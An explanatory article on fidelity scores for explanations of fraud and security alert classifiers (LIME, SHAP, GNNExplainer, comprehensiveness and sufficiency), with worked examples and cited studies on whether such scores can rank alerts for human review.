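# Fidelity scores for explanations of classifier alerts, and their use in ranking alerts for human review

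## Alerts, human reviewers and explanations of single predictions

Banks, payment firms and computer security teams use classifiers to pick out the few events that may be fraud or an attack. A classifier is a program that learns from past data to sort cases into categories. An alert is a case that the classifier has flagged as positive and that a person has yet to check. Many classifiers are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, so developers often add a second program that explains a single prediction after the classifier has made it. This is called a post-hoc local explanation. A fidelity score measures how well the explanation matches what the classifier did (many papers call this property faithfulness). Some researchers have also proposed using the score to help decide which alerts deserve a reviewer's time.

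### One alert, from event to decision

Himmelhuber, Dold and colleagues (2022), in *Detection, Explanation and Filtering of Cyber Attacks Combining Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Methods*, monitored a small factory test rig that had a conveyor belt, a camera, a controller and several servers running applications. They stored its activity as a graph, with applications, machines and data variables as nodes and each access or connection as a link. They trained a classifier on a period of normal operation, then used it to score new links by how unexpected they were. One flagged link ran from an application, App4, to a variable holding a device's hardware revision. That variable contains text, whereas App4 usually reads numbers.

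An intruder might well read such a variable, because version details help in finding known weaknesses. A harmless software update that now checks which hardware it runs on might also read it. The classifier score, which estimates how likely the case is to be positive, does not show which of these happened. In a working factory, a reviewer has to find out who last changed App4 and what else the same machine did that day, and then either close the alert or pass it on for a full investigation. On the test rig, the researchers already knew the answer because they had staged reads of this kind as one of their attack scenarios.

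### Why most alerts are false

A true positive is an alert that is right, and a false positive is one that is wrong. A false negative is a real case of fraud or attack that nobody gets to see as an alert. Two ratios follow from the counts:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of alerts that are right;
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real cases that the system finds.

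Precision can more or less be measured from ordinary review work, because reviewers record a verdict on each alert they open. Recall is much harder to measure. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), which reports a test of its method with fraud analysts at a large Dutch bank, describes the usual arrangement, in which analysts inspect the positives and nobody looks at the negatives any further.

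Precision depends heavily on how rare the target cases are. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts card fraud in 2024 at roughly 0.015% of payments by number and 0.033% by value. In a million card payments, about 150 are fraudulent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate payments. These figures are invented, but neither describes a bad classifier. Such a classifier would raise 135 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones. Its precision would be 2.6%, so a reviewer would open about 38 alerts for each fraud found.

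If fraud made up 1% of payments, the same classifier would raise 9,000 true alerts and 4,950 false ones, and precision would be 65%. Nothing about the classifier has changed between the two cases. With base rate π (the share of all cases that are really positive), recall r, and f for the share of negatives wrongly flagged, the relation is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is even smaller. For half its alerts to be true at the real rate of card fraud, the classifier could flag no more than one legitimate payment in about 7,400. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) credit Axelsson with formalising this obstacle for alert triage as the base-rate fallacy, and regard it as a main cause of overload two decades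 later.

The phrase "false positive rate" has two meanings. In statistics it means f, which is 0.5% in the example. People who work with alerts often use it for the share of alerts that are false, which is above 97% in the same example.

### The review queue

A security operations centre watches an organisation's networks and machines. Its first step in handling an alert is triage, which means deciding whether the alert is justified. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) describes the common division of labour into three levels. Entry-level analysts with up to two years' experience follow written procedures, a second level correlates evidence across systems, and a third handles the most technically demanding cases. The least experienced analysts therefore tend to see an alert first.

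Even a single tool can produce a large volume of alerts. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, recorded alerts from one monitoring program on 44 application servers at a real company. Six detection rules produced 15,060 alerts in just under six days. Of these, 1,866 came from an attack the researchers had simulated, leaving over 13,000 false alerts, or more than 2,000 a day. The dataset's 12% base rate is a poor guide to ordinary weeks, when there may be no attack at all.

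The best evidence on ordinary conditions is somewhat older. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the operations centre of an American supercomputing facility. The centre had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Even the lower figure is more than 2,600 alerts per person per day, although an automatic blocking system dealt with some of them from 2020. About one in ten thousand alerts had any connection with a successful attack. Ndichu and colleagues cite that figure in their 2026 survey as consistent with modern conditions. However, it comes from one research facility with an unusually open network, and a bank's figure could differ a good deal.

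Yang and colleagues also examined the rest of the alerts and found that at least 27% recorded failed attacks and another 49% were benign triggers. In a benign trigger, the detection rule matches the kind of event it was written to match, but the event has a legitimate business reason. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps to support an old system. In interviews for *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that practitioners attribute most of their false positives to benign triggers. A benign trigger could also be counted as a correct detection, since the rule was right about the event. But a reviewer with a full queue cares more about whether there was an attack, so from here on "false positive" means an alert raised when there was no attack, which includes benign triggers.

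Published test data can be misleading here. Across the eight datasets that Uetz and colleagues used, true alerts range from 44 out of 9,186 to 13,612 out of 13,861. Even for a single staged attack, the share of true alerts was under 1% with one monitoring tool and 33% with another. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) uses real alerts from a university's operations centre, which people had sorted into important and irrelevant, and draws 10,000 of each for training and testing. That is a sensible way to train a model, but precision measured on a half-and-half sample will not hold in a queue where only a tiny fraction of alerts matters.

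A fraud analyst reviewing an alert has the transaction, the customer's history and a classifier score. Weerts and colleagues warn that raw scores are often poorly calibrated, so a score of 0.9 need not mean that nine in ten such alerts are fraud. They also give money laundering as an example of a field where nobody has verified the true class of every past transaction.

No team of ordinary size can read every alert, so alerts can be ranked or discarded to limit what people see. Ranking orders the alerts for review and keeps all of them in the queue. Uetz and colleagues model the reviewer as working down from the highest risk score until time runs out. With discarding, software removes some alerts before anyone sees them.

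Alerts can be ranked without explanations. Uetz and colleagues used only the timing, variety, rarity and severity of alerts, and reached an average AUROC of 0.92 on datasets held out from the tuning, against 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than random order. Any ranking built on explanations should be compared with simple methods like this one.

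### What an explanation of one alert contains

Three methods come up again and again in work on alerts, and they return different things.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It makes many copies of the case with different parts switched off, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. This simple model is called a surrogate model, and it only needs to imitate the classifier around this one case. The reader gets a short list of features with weights for or against the prediction. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a log line about a failed login, from which LIME would pick out "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin". If the classifier behaves too irregularly even close to the case, no short list of weights will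 imitate it well. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this, and suggested estimating how faithful each explanation is and showing the estimate to the user.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a number. These numbers and a base value, the average output when nothing is known about the case, add up to the prediction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the base value for the App4 alert is 0.02, and SHAP assigns +0.45 to the text data type, +0.30 to the choice of variable and −0.05 to the time of day. The total is 0.72, the classifier score. Each contribution is an average over all the orders in which the features could be revealed, so the method needs a rule for what the classifier would output while some features are still unknown. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of this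 rule changes the answer. Two sets of SHAP values can both add up to 0.72 but divide the credit differently among the features.

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) explains predictions made by graph neural networks, classifiers that work on graphs by repeatedly passing information between neighbouring nodes. Given one prediction, the method searches for a small subgraph, together with a few features of its nodes, that by itself keeps the prediction as probable as possible. For the App4 alert, the result contained the application, the hardware variable and the fact that the variable holds text, and left out other nodes and links as unimportant. The method has also been used in fraud detection, for instance in *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025).

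### Four questions about the same alert

With an explanation on the screen next to the score, a reviewer has several kinds of information that are easy to run together.

| Question | What answers it | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| How sure is the classifier? | The classifier score | The classifier and the case |
| Is the alert true? | An investigation | What actually happened |
| Does the explanation match the classifier? | A fidelity score | The classifier and the explanation |
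| Does the explanation convince the reviewer? | Its plausibility to that person | The explanation and its reader |

Whether an explanation matches the classifier, whether the classifier has a good reason for its prediction, and whether an alert is a real attack are separate questions, and their answers can differ in almost any combination. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The explanation was useful because it matched the classifier and so exposed a bad reason for the prediction. An explanation can also correctly identify an outdated Java version as the reason for an alert when there is no attack.

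Plausibility is also distinct from faithfulness. Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security practitioners and interviewed 24, and found them willing to accept explanations that seemed relevant and backed by evidence even where the model's accuracy was lower. Kalakoti and colleagues measure the two properties separately. They test faithfulness against the model, and assess plausibility by comparing the explanations with five features that the centre's analysts consider important.

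Himmelhuber and colleagues proposed, for the factory rig, that an alert should be treated as more likely to be false if its explanation matches the classifier poorly. They had a learning program derive general rules from the classifier's predictions. One rule describes suspicious reads by App4 of variables that do not hold real numbers. For each alert that a rule covers, their fidelity score measures the overlap between the rule and the subgraph from GNNExplainer. They suggested filtering out alerts with low scores, or using the scores to set the order of review. Alerts with no matching rule are a separate group, because the method does not cover them and there is no fidelity to measure.

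This might work because a rule learned from many predictions describes how the classifier usually behaves. A poor match therefore suggests that the classifier reached this alert in an unusual way, and perhaps that is when it makes mistakes. *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability* (2021), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, found lower average fidelity for false positives than for true positives in a task about molecules. But the score is calculated only from the rule and the subgraph, not from whether an intruder controlled App4, so any link between fidelity and correctness has to be established with data on alerts whose outcomes somebody has checked.

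## Fidelity as agreement between a simple model and the classifier

The score from the factory rig compares two explanations of the same alert. The usual fidelity score for LIME instead measures how closely the surrogate model's outputs match the classifier's on inputs near the alert. How LIME builds the surrogate determines what this score can detect.

### How LIME fits its surrogate model

Suppose a text classifier gives the log line about a failed login a score of 0.90 for being part of an attack. The method of Ribeiro and colleagues explains such a prediction in four steps.

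1. Perturb the alert. LIME makes several thousand copies of the line, each with a random selection of parts removed, such as "admin" or the port number. A row of ones and zeros, z′, records which parts the copy z still has.
2. Query the classifier, which gives each copy a score f(z).
3. Weight by distance. A copy at distance D from the alert gets the weight w(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), which is 1 for the alert itself and shrinks towards 0 further away. The number σ, the kernel width, sets how large the neighbourhood is.
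4. Fit a linear model. LIME picks a handful of parts and gives each a coefficient. The surrogate's output g(z′) is a constant plus the coefficients of the parts that are present.

The fit makes the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the copies:

L = Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

An error on an altered copy close to the original input adds more to the loss than the same error on a distant copy. Ribeiro and colleagues also penalize complexity, which for text means capping the number of words in the explanation. Without this penalty, the loss would be smaller and the explanation harder to read.

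Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* that the published LIME software differs from the LIME paper in two ways. The software includes a constant term that the paper's formula omits, and it measures D between the rows of ones and zeros instead of between the original inputs. Anyone who rebuilds LIME from the paper alone may therefore get different scores.

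### From the loss to a score for each alert

The loss grows with the number of copies and with their weights, so it cannot be compared between alerts. The coefficient of determination, R², puts it on a common scale. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, write it for a single case as

R² = 1 − Σ w(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ w(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²

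where f̄ is the classifier's average score over the copies. The numerator is LIME's own loss. The denominator is the loss of a model that ignores its input and answers f̄ every time. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, spell out the scale: 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than the best constant, and anything below 0 is worse than that constant.

Here are four copies of the log line with invented scores, all given the same weight to keep the arithmetic short.

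| Copy of the line | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Port number removed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| "admin" removed | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Failed password" removed | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The classifier's average output is 0.675. The simple model's squared errors add up to 0.015, and the squared distances of the classifier's outputs from their average add up to 0.2075. R² is therefore 1 − 0.015/0.2075, or about 0.93, which most people would call a good match.

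Suppose that for another log line, the classifier scores four copies 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, and the surrogate scores each of them 0.90. No error exceeds 0.01, but the classifier's average is also 0.90, so the numerator and the denominator are both 0.0002 and R² is 0. The surrogate's root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) is 0.007, much lower than the 0.061 for the surrogate in the table.

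R² measures the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the simple model accounts for, and around the second line the scores hardly vary. This can happen when a line contains several signs of an attack and any one of them is enough for the classifier, so removing one changes almost nothing. A queue sorted by R² would put that alert last, even though the classifier is confident about it.

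The zero R² is reasonable in one respect, because a surrogate that always outputs 0.90 has no coefficients to show the reviewer which parts of the input matter. But R² can be the same whether the explanation is empty because the classifier barely reacts to changes in the input or the explanation misdescribes the classifier. Showing the RMSE next to R² would distinguish these cases.

The same arithmetic makes R² sensitive to which copies are counted. If the last row of the table is left out and the surrogate stays the same, the average squared error falls from 0.0038 to 0.0017, but R² drops from 0.93 to 0.75 even though the match is closer. A smaller kernel width has the same effect more gradually, because it reduces the weight of distant copies, where the classifier's score tends to change most.

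### Neighbourhood width, sampling and chance

The kernel width, σ, has a large effect on the weights. A copy at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.97 when σ is 3, 0.64 when σ is 0.75, and almost 0 when σ is 0.1. Gaudel and colleagues tried different widths on a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) trained on a small dataset of wines. At σ = 0.1, almost all the weight was on the case itself, and LIME returned a list of zeros. Raising σ from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

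*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) also used wine data and a random forest, but measured RMSE. LIME's error was 0.041 at σ = 0.1 and 0.545 at σ = 4. The narrowest neighbourhood therefore looks best by RMSE, whereas in the R² experiment the surrogate collapsed there. The two experiments used different sampling, so the comparison is loose, but the pattern is what we would expect from the worked examples.

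*OptiLIME* (2020) reports that as the width grows, R² falls on average but repeated runs agree better. Its method searches for the largest width that still reaches an R² chosen by the user. That seems sensible for studying one case. In ranking a queue by R², it would remove most of the signal, because every alert would have an R² near the target and the differences between alerts would show up in the widths.

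If all alerts share one width σ, part of the gap between two alerts' scores reflects how well that σ suits each of them. For three time series judged by the same deep neural network, Gaudel and colleagues found the highest R² at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for choosing σ on real data, and warns against taking LIME's default explanations at face value. Shrestha and colleagues give LIME's default width as ¾√n for n features, or about 2.9 for an alert with 15 features, and argue that a neighbourhood of that size is not really local.

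Gaudel and colleagues also explained transparent models, where they knew which features mattered, and the width with the highest R² tended to be the one at which the explanation recovered most of those features. So R² looks like a decent guide for choosing among explanations of one case. It is less suited to ranking different alerts, because it also depends on the variation around each alert.

How LIME draws the copies also matters. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (June 2026), Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene explained network intrusion classifiers trained on CIC-IDS-2018, a public set of about 16 million traffic records from a simulated organisation. They drew the copies from five probability distributions and ran each configuration 30 times, with 5,000 copies per run. To measure stability, they took the top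 ten features from each run and divided the number that two lists share by the number that appear in either. With a decision tree as the surrogate, this overlap was 0.71 for a decision tree classifier under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which means that about eight of the ten features matched. Under a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail, it reached 0.99 for a nearest-neighbour classifier.

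The copies are random even when every setting is fixed. *Green LIME* (2025) describes runs on the same case that give conflicting explanations. R² also varies, because it is estimated from a random sample, and the OptiLIME experiments show it scattering around its downward trend. An alert near a threshold can therefore fall on either side by chance. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate. Averaging over runs helps, but 30 runs of 5,000 copies require 150,000 classifier queries for one alert.

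### What newer variants gain

S-LIME, a variant of LIME by Gaudel and colleagues, draws copies at roughly the distance set by σ and weights them all equally, so a small σ no longer leaves the surrogate with a single point to fit. HF-LIME, another variant, by Shrestha and colleagues, also samples close to the case, and replaces the straight-line surrogate with one that can bend at several points.

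Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, fit a decision tree, soften its yes-or-no splits into gradual ones, and then tune it like a neural network. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene replace the linear model with an ordinary decision tree or a random forest.

| Source | Classifier and data | Measure | LIME | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudel and colleagues | Neural network, criminal justice records | R² | 0.31 | 0.79 |
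| Gaudel and colleagues | Random forest, same records | R² | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Neural network, credit data, default width | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.650 | 0.308 |
| Bouyahia and Kalogeratos | Neural network, California house prices | R² | 0.297 | 0.960 |
| Bouyahia and Kalogeratos | Neural network, house prices in Ames, Iowa | R² | 0.865 | 0.713 |
| Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene | XGBoost, network traffic, Gaussian sampling | R² | 0.047 | about 1.0 |

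Across five datasets and three types of classifier, HF-LIME's RMSE was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same local sampling with a linear surrogate. LEMON had itself cut LIME's error by 47%. In the credit example LEMON scores 0.321, so almost all of the gain there comes from sampling nearby and very little from HF-LIME's nonlinear surrogate.

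LIME's error of 0.650 is very high for scores between 0 and 1, since a surrogate that always output 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5. The error must be this high partly because LIME fits its surrogate to samples from the whole feature space, whereas the researchers scored it on 50,000 points from the neighbourhood.

The near-perfect R² on network traffic calls for more caution. A decision tree that can keep splitting will reproduce every example in its training set, including the noise. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene say R² is typically computed on the perturbed copies themselves, where a deep enough tree scores near 1 whether or not it has learned anything about the neighbourhood. Fresh copies would be a fairer test. Their result also comes from only three explained cases, one from each of three traffic classes. The linear surrogate's weak result is easier to trust, and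 it matters because XGBoost, which builds many small trees in sequence, was the most accurate of their four classifiers.

Better local sampling may not be enough for tree-based classifiers in general. A random forest's score stays flat over small regions and then jumps, so a linear model fitted to a very small neighbourhood correctly has zero slope. This is why S-LIME brings no improvement in the second row of the table.

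More flexible surrogates can give less consistent explanations, and they don't always fit better. On images of handwritten digits, the neural decision trees raised R² from 0.243 to 0.577, but the agreement between repeated explanations fell from 0.980 to 0.816. On the Ames data, the plain linear model fits better and is also easier to read. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs can help in finding the most faithful explanation. That may be true for a researcher who can compare several explanations, but a reviewer who sees only one can't tell which run it came from.

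A surrogate can also reach an R² of 1 trivially, if it is the classifier itself. Lundberg and Lee remark that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model can't be, because it is too hard to understand. A report of a fidelity score should therefore state how complex the surrogate was. It should also state the formula, because Nanduri and colleagues weight the copies by distance, while the R² formulas in the two tree studies count them all equally. An R² of 0.8 from one tool may therefore mean something very different from an R² of 0.8 from another.

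### Why SHAP always agrees at the alert

SHAP's contributions always add up to the classifier score because of how the method is defined, so this agreement is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Lundberg and Lee call the property local accuracy, and other writers call it completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a property of this kind is a theorem about a method, so it holds for any dataset or classifier.

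One common way of computing SHAP values, Kernel SHAP, shows how this comes about. Like LIME, it makes copies of the case with features switched off and fits a weighted linear model. Its weights do not depend on a kernel width, however. For M features, a copy that keeps k of them gets the weight

(M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k))

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With three features, a copy that keeps one or two of them has a weight of 1/3. When k is 0 or M, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. An infinite weight allows no error at all, so the fit must match the classifier exactly at two points, the one where nothing is known and the alert itself. In practice the software builds these two constraints in and fits whatever freedom is left. LIME has no such constraint, which is why the surrogate in the earlier table could answer 0.85 for a line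 that the classifier scored at 0.90.

The check is weak because an explanation still passes when its contributions are scrambled. In the invented figures for the App4 alert, swapping the contributions of the text data type (+0.45) and the time of day (−0.05) leaves the total at 0.72.

Correct SHAP values can also mislead about how the classifier behaves on inputs near an alert. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.72 when two features are both present, and 0.02 otherwise. SHAP splits the difference of 0.70 equally, giving each feature 0.35. The total is right, but someone who removed one feature and relied on the remaining contribution would expect an output of 0.37, when the classifier actually outputs 0.02. Finding this error requires querying the classifier on inputs other than the alert, as computing R² for LIME does.

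Nanduri and colleagues measured the fidelity of SHAP by comparing the sum of the contributions with the prediction of a neural network that detects faults in power lines. They obtained a fidelity of 1.00 and concluded that the explanations were faithful, but SHAP guarantees that the sum matches the prediction. Their random forest scored 0.985, which they attributed to tree ensembles being harder to approximate. If the guarantee holds exactly, the shortfall more likely comes from the computation, for example from comparing the sum with a slightly different output. This kind of score is useful for catching software errors, but it cannot rank alerts, since every alert should get the same value.

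### A test with a planted cause

Agreement in outputs doesn't show that the explanation identifies the right features, and on ordinary data nobody knows what those are. To create cases with a known cause, Praher and colleagues trained a neural network to detect singing in short excerpts of music, using 93 songs, and then altered excerpts very slightly so that the network's answer changed from "singing" to "no singing" or vice versa.

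LIME explained each prediction in terms of 20 blocks, made by cutting the excerpt's spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time) into five time slices and four frequency bands. It used 8,192 copies per explanation, which had been enough for stable results in earlier trials. For the cleanest test, the researchers kept only the strongest block of each alteration and selected the excerpts where that block alone still flipped the answer. LIME ranked the altered block as the most important in fewer than half of these excerpts overall.

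They also compared the fidelity, measured by R², of explanations that named the altered block with that of explanations that did not. The correct explanations scored only slightly higher on average, and the two ranges overlapped so heavily that no one could have told from the score alone which explanations were right. In an easier trial, the researchers drew large shapes on the spectrogram until the network detected singing. LIME found these shapes, and its explanations had fairly high fidelity.

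Fidelity did not come close to separating correct explanations from wrong ones well enough to help a reviewer, even allowing for two limitations of the experiment. First, the experiment counts an explanation as correct if it identifies the altered block, which caused the answer to change. LIME is designed to find the block with the most influence on the final score, and that could be a different block if the excerpt was already close to the network's threshold. A few of the explanations counted as wrong may therefore have correctly identified the most influential block. Second, deliberately crafted alterations are harder to explain than most of what passes through an alert queue.

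The result makes sense because R² compares the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's over thousands of copies of the excerpt, most of which differ from it in many blocks at once. A surrogate can match the classifier well on average and still rank the wrong block first. Removing the named features and measuring the change in the classifier's score tests those features more directly.

### Explanations in words

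Readers increasingly receive explanations as sentences. In the system of Nanduri and colleagues, a large language model receives the SHAP or LIME results and writes five short points for readers without technical training. The fidelity score applies only to those results, not to the text the language model writes. However, the score is also part of the language model's input, so it could well appear in the text as a sign of reliability.

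For text there is no surrogate to run, but one can still ask whether an explanation helps someone predict the classifier. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a test on this idea for language models that explain their own answers. A model gets a case, such as a patient's record, and gives a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. An observer then has to predict the model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

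gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Misleading explanations make the gain negative.

The researchers tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. The observers were five language models, several of them among the 18 tested. Most pairs were two real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the unnatural copies that LIME can produce. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

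It ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 43% on diabetes records. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers into predicting the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on into four men, citing a principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were swapped.

A positive gain could mean only that any sensible explanation of the answer helps. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The gain, a little over 30% in most families, fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. They take this consistent difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the original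 model's workings. For an alert, a generic but sensible paragraph about why such transactions look suspicious might score nearly as well as a real account of what the classifier did.

The method could be applied to alerts by showing an observer the text and asking what the classifier would do with a neighbouring transaction. It would be hard to turn into a score for each alert, though, because the measure is coarse for a single case. Mayne and colleagues describe it as an average, and averaging over thousands of pairs makes this hard to see. If the observer already gets seven of ten neighbouring transactions right, guessing one of the other three correctly raises the gain from 0 to 33%.

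## Fidelity as the effect of removing features, and as overlap between explanations

If the classifier score hardly changes when the features named in an explanation are removed, the classifier probably wasn't relying on them. This test needs no surrogate model and works for any explanation that picks out part of the input.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two usual forms of the test come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. With f(x) for the classifier score on the whole input and R for the named features, they are:

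- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R), the drop when the named features are gone;
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone), the drop when only the named features remain.

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, because a high value means the features are not sufficient.

Suppose an explanation for the failed-login line, which the classifier scored at 0.90, names "Failed password" and "admin". Suppose also that the classifier gives 0.15 to the line without these two parts and 0.85 to the two parts alone (these scores are also invented). Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, which are both good results.

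An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other when features overlap or depend on each other. In the second log line from the discussion of R², any one of several signs was enough for a score of about 0.9. An explanation that names just one of them has a comprehensiveness near 0, which is poor, because the other signs keep the score up. Its sufficiency is also near 0, which is good, because that one sign is enough. The explanation is correct but incomplete. The opposite happens with the classifier that outputs 0.72 when two features are both present and 0.02 otherwise. An explanation that names one of the two has a comprehensiveness of 0.70, which is very good, and a sufficiency of 0.70, which is very poor.

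Either measure can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after the supposed reasons for its prediction were removed, a result DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive.

Comprehensiveness also cannot exceed the alert's classifier score, f(x), because that score cannot fall below zero when features are removed. An alert with a score of 0.55, for example, can never reach a comprehensiveness of 0.60. A queue sorted by comprehensiveness would therefore partly repeat the order of the classifier scores. Dividing comprehensiveness by f(x) removes this limit, but not all of the dependence on the classifier score.

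The length of the explanation matters too. An explanation that names every part of the line has perfect sufficiency but is useless to the reviewer. For methods that give every word a weight, DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the number of words in advance, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. For an alert with 15 features, 1% is less than one feature, so a fixed count such as three or five makes more sense. Naming more features usually raises comprehensiveness, but *CID* (2025), which applies both measures to tabular data, notes that interactions and correlations between features can make the classifier's output go up and down as the number of features grows.

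For comparison, DeYoung and colleagues also scored explanations that ranked the words at random. These are some of their averages for one classifier design, with text length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Task | Average length | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
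| Checking factual claims | 327 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Logic of sentence pairs | 16 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME beats random choice throughout the table, so the measures do reflect a real difference between explanations. But LIME's sufficiency on the sentence pairs, 0.389, is worse than that of random explanations on the other two tasks. Rejecting every explanation with a sufficiency above 0.35 would exclude LIME's explanations on the sentence pairs but accept random ones on the film reviews.

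### The same tests in security papers and on graphs

Papers on security classifiers often run these checks under other names. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, use three of them on malware, phishing and network intrusion data:

- The deduction test gives the named features random values and leaves the rest alone. The prediction should change.
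- The synthetic test keeps the named features and gives all the others random values. The prediction should stay the same.
- The augmentation test copies the named features into a case from another class. The classifier should now assign that case to the class of the original.

The deduction test corresponds to comprehensiveness, and the synthetic test to sufficiency. The augmentation test is a harder test of sufficiency, because the remaining features come from a real input, such as a harmless connection, and may count against an alert.

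Shreekumar and colleagues report the share of altered cases that receive the original prediction. For a single alteration of a single alert, the result is only yes or no. If the classifier flags everything above 0.5 and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the prediction is unchanged, so the explanation fails the deduction test even though its comprehensiveness is 0.35. A graded score for one alert would require many random replacements, or many harmless cases to copy the features into.

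The best explanation method depended on the test. Occlusion, which alters features and records how the output changes, did best on the deduction test. This is unsurprising because the test applies much the same operation that occlusion uses to build its explanations. The researchers' own system, a classifier that produces an explanation with each prediction, did best on the synthetic test for three of the five datasets.

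For graphs, the corresponding measures are fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines fidelity-plus as the change in accuracy or predicted probability after masking the important part of the graph, and fidelity-minus as the change after keeping only that part. A good explanation has high fidelity-plus and low fidelity-minus. *ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (2023) describes the two measures as showing whether the explanation is necessary and whether it is sufficient. The survey does not recommend the accuracy or the probability version over the other, but notes that the probability version is more sensitive, because the probability can change a lot before the predicted class does.

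The definitions vary from paper to paper. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, subtract the drop from 1, so a high fidelity-minus is good. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) introduces fidelity-plus as the effect of removing important parts, but next to the formula describes it as a measure of how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction, which fidelity-minus normally measures. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found the same problem across the whole field, where papers use one term for several quantities and also give the same quantity several names.

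Some papers combine the two scores into a characterization score, the weighted harmonic mean of fidelity-plus and 1 minus fidelity-minus (in the survey's sense). With equal weights, the failed-login line gets 2 × 0.75 × 0.95 / (0.75 + 0.95), or about 0.84. A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so the line with several redundant signs, whose fidelity-plus and fidelity-minus are both 0.01, gets about 0.02. It goes to the bottom of the queue, as it did under R².

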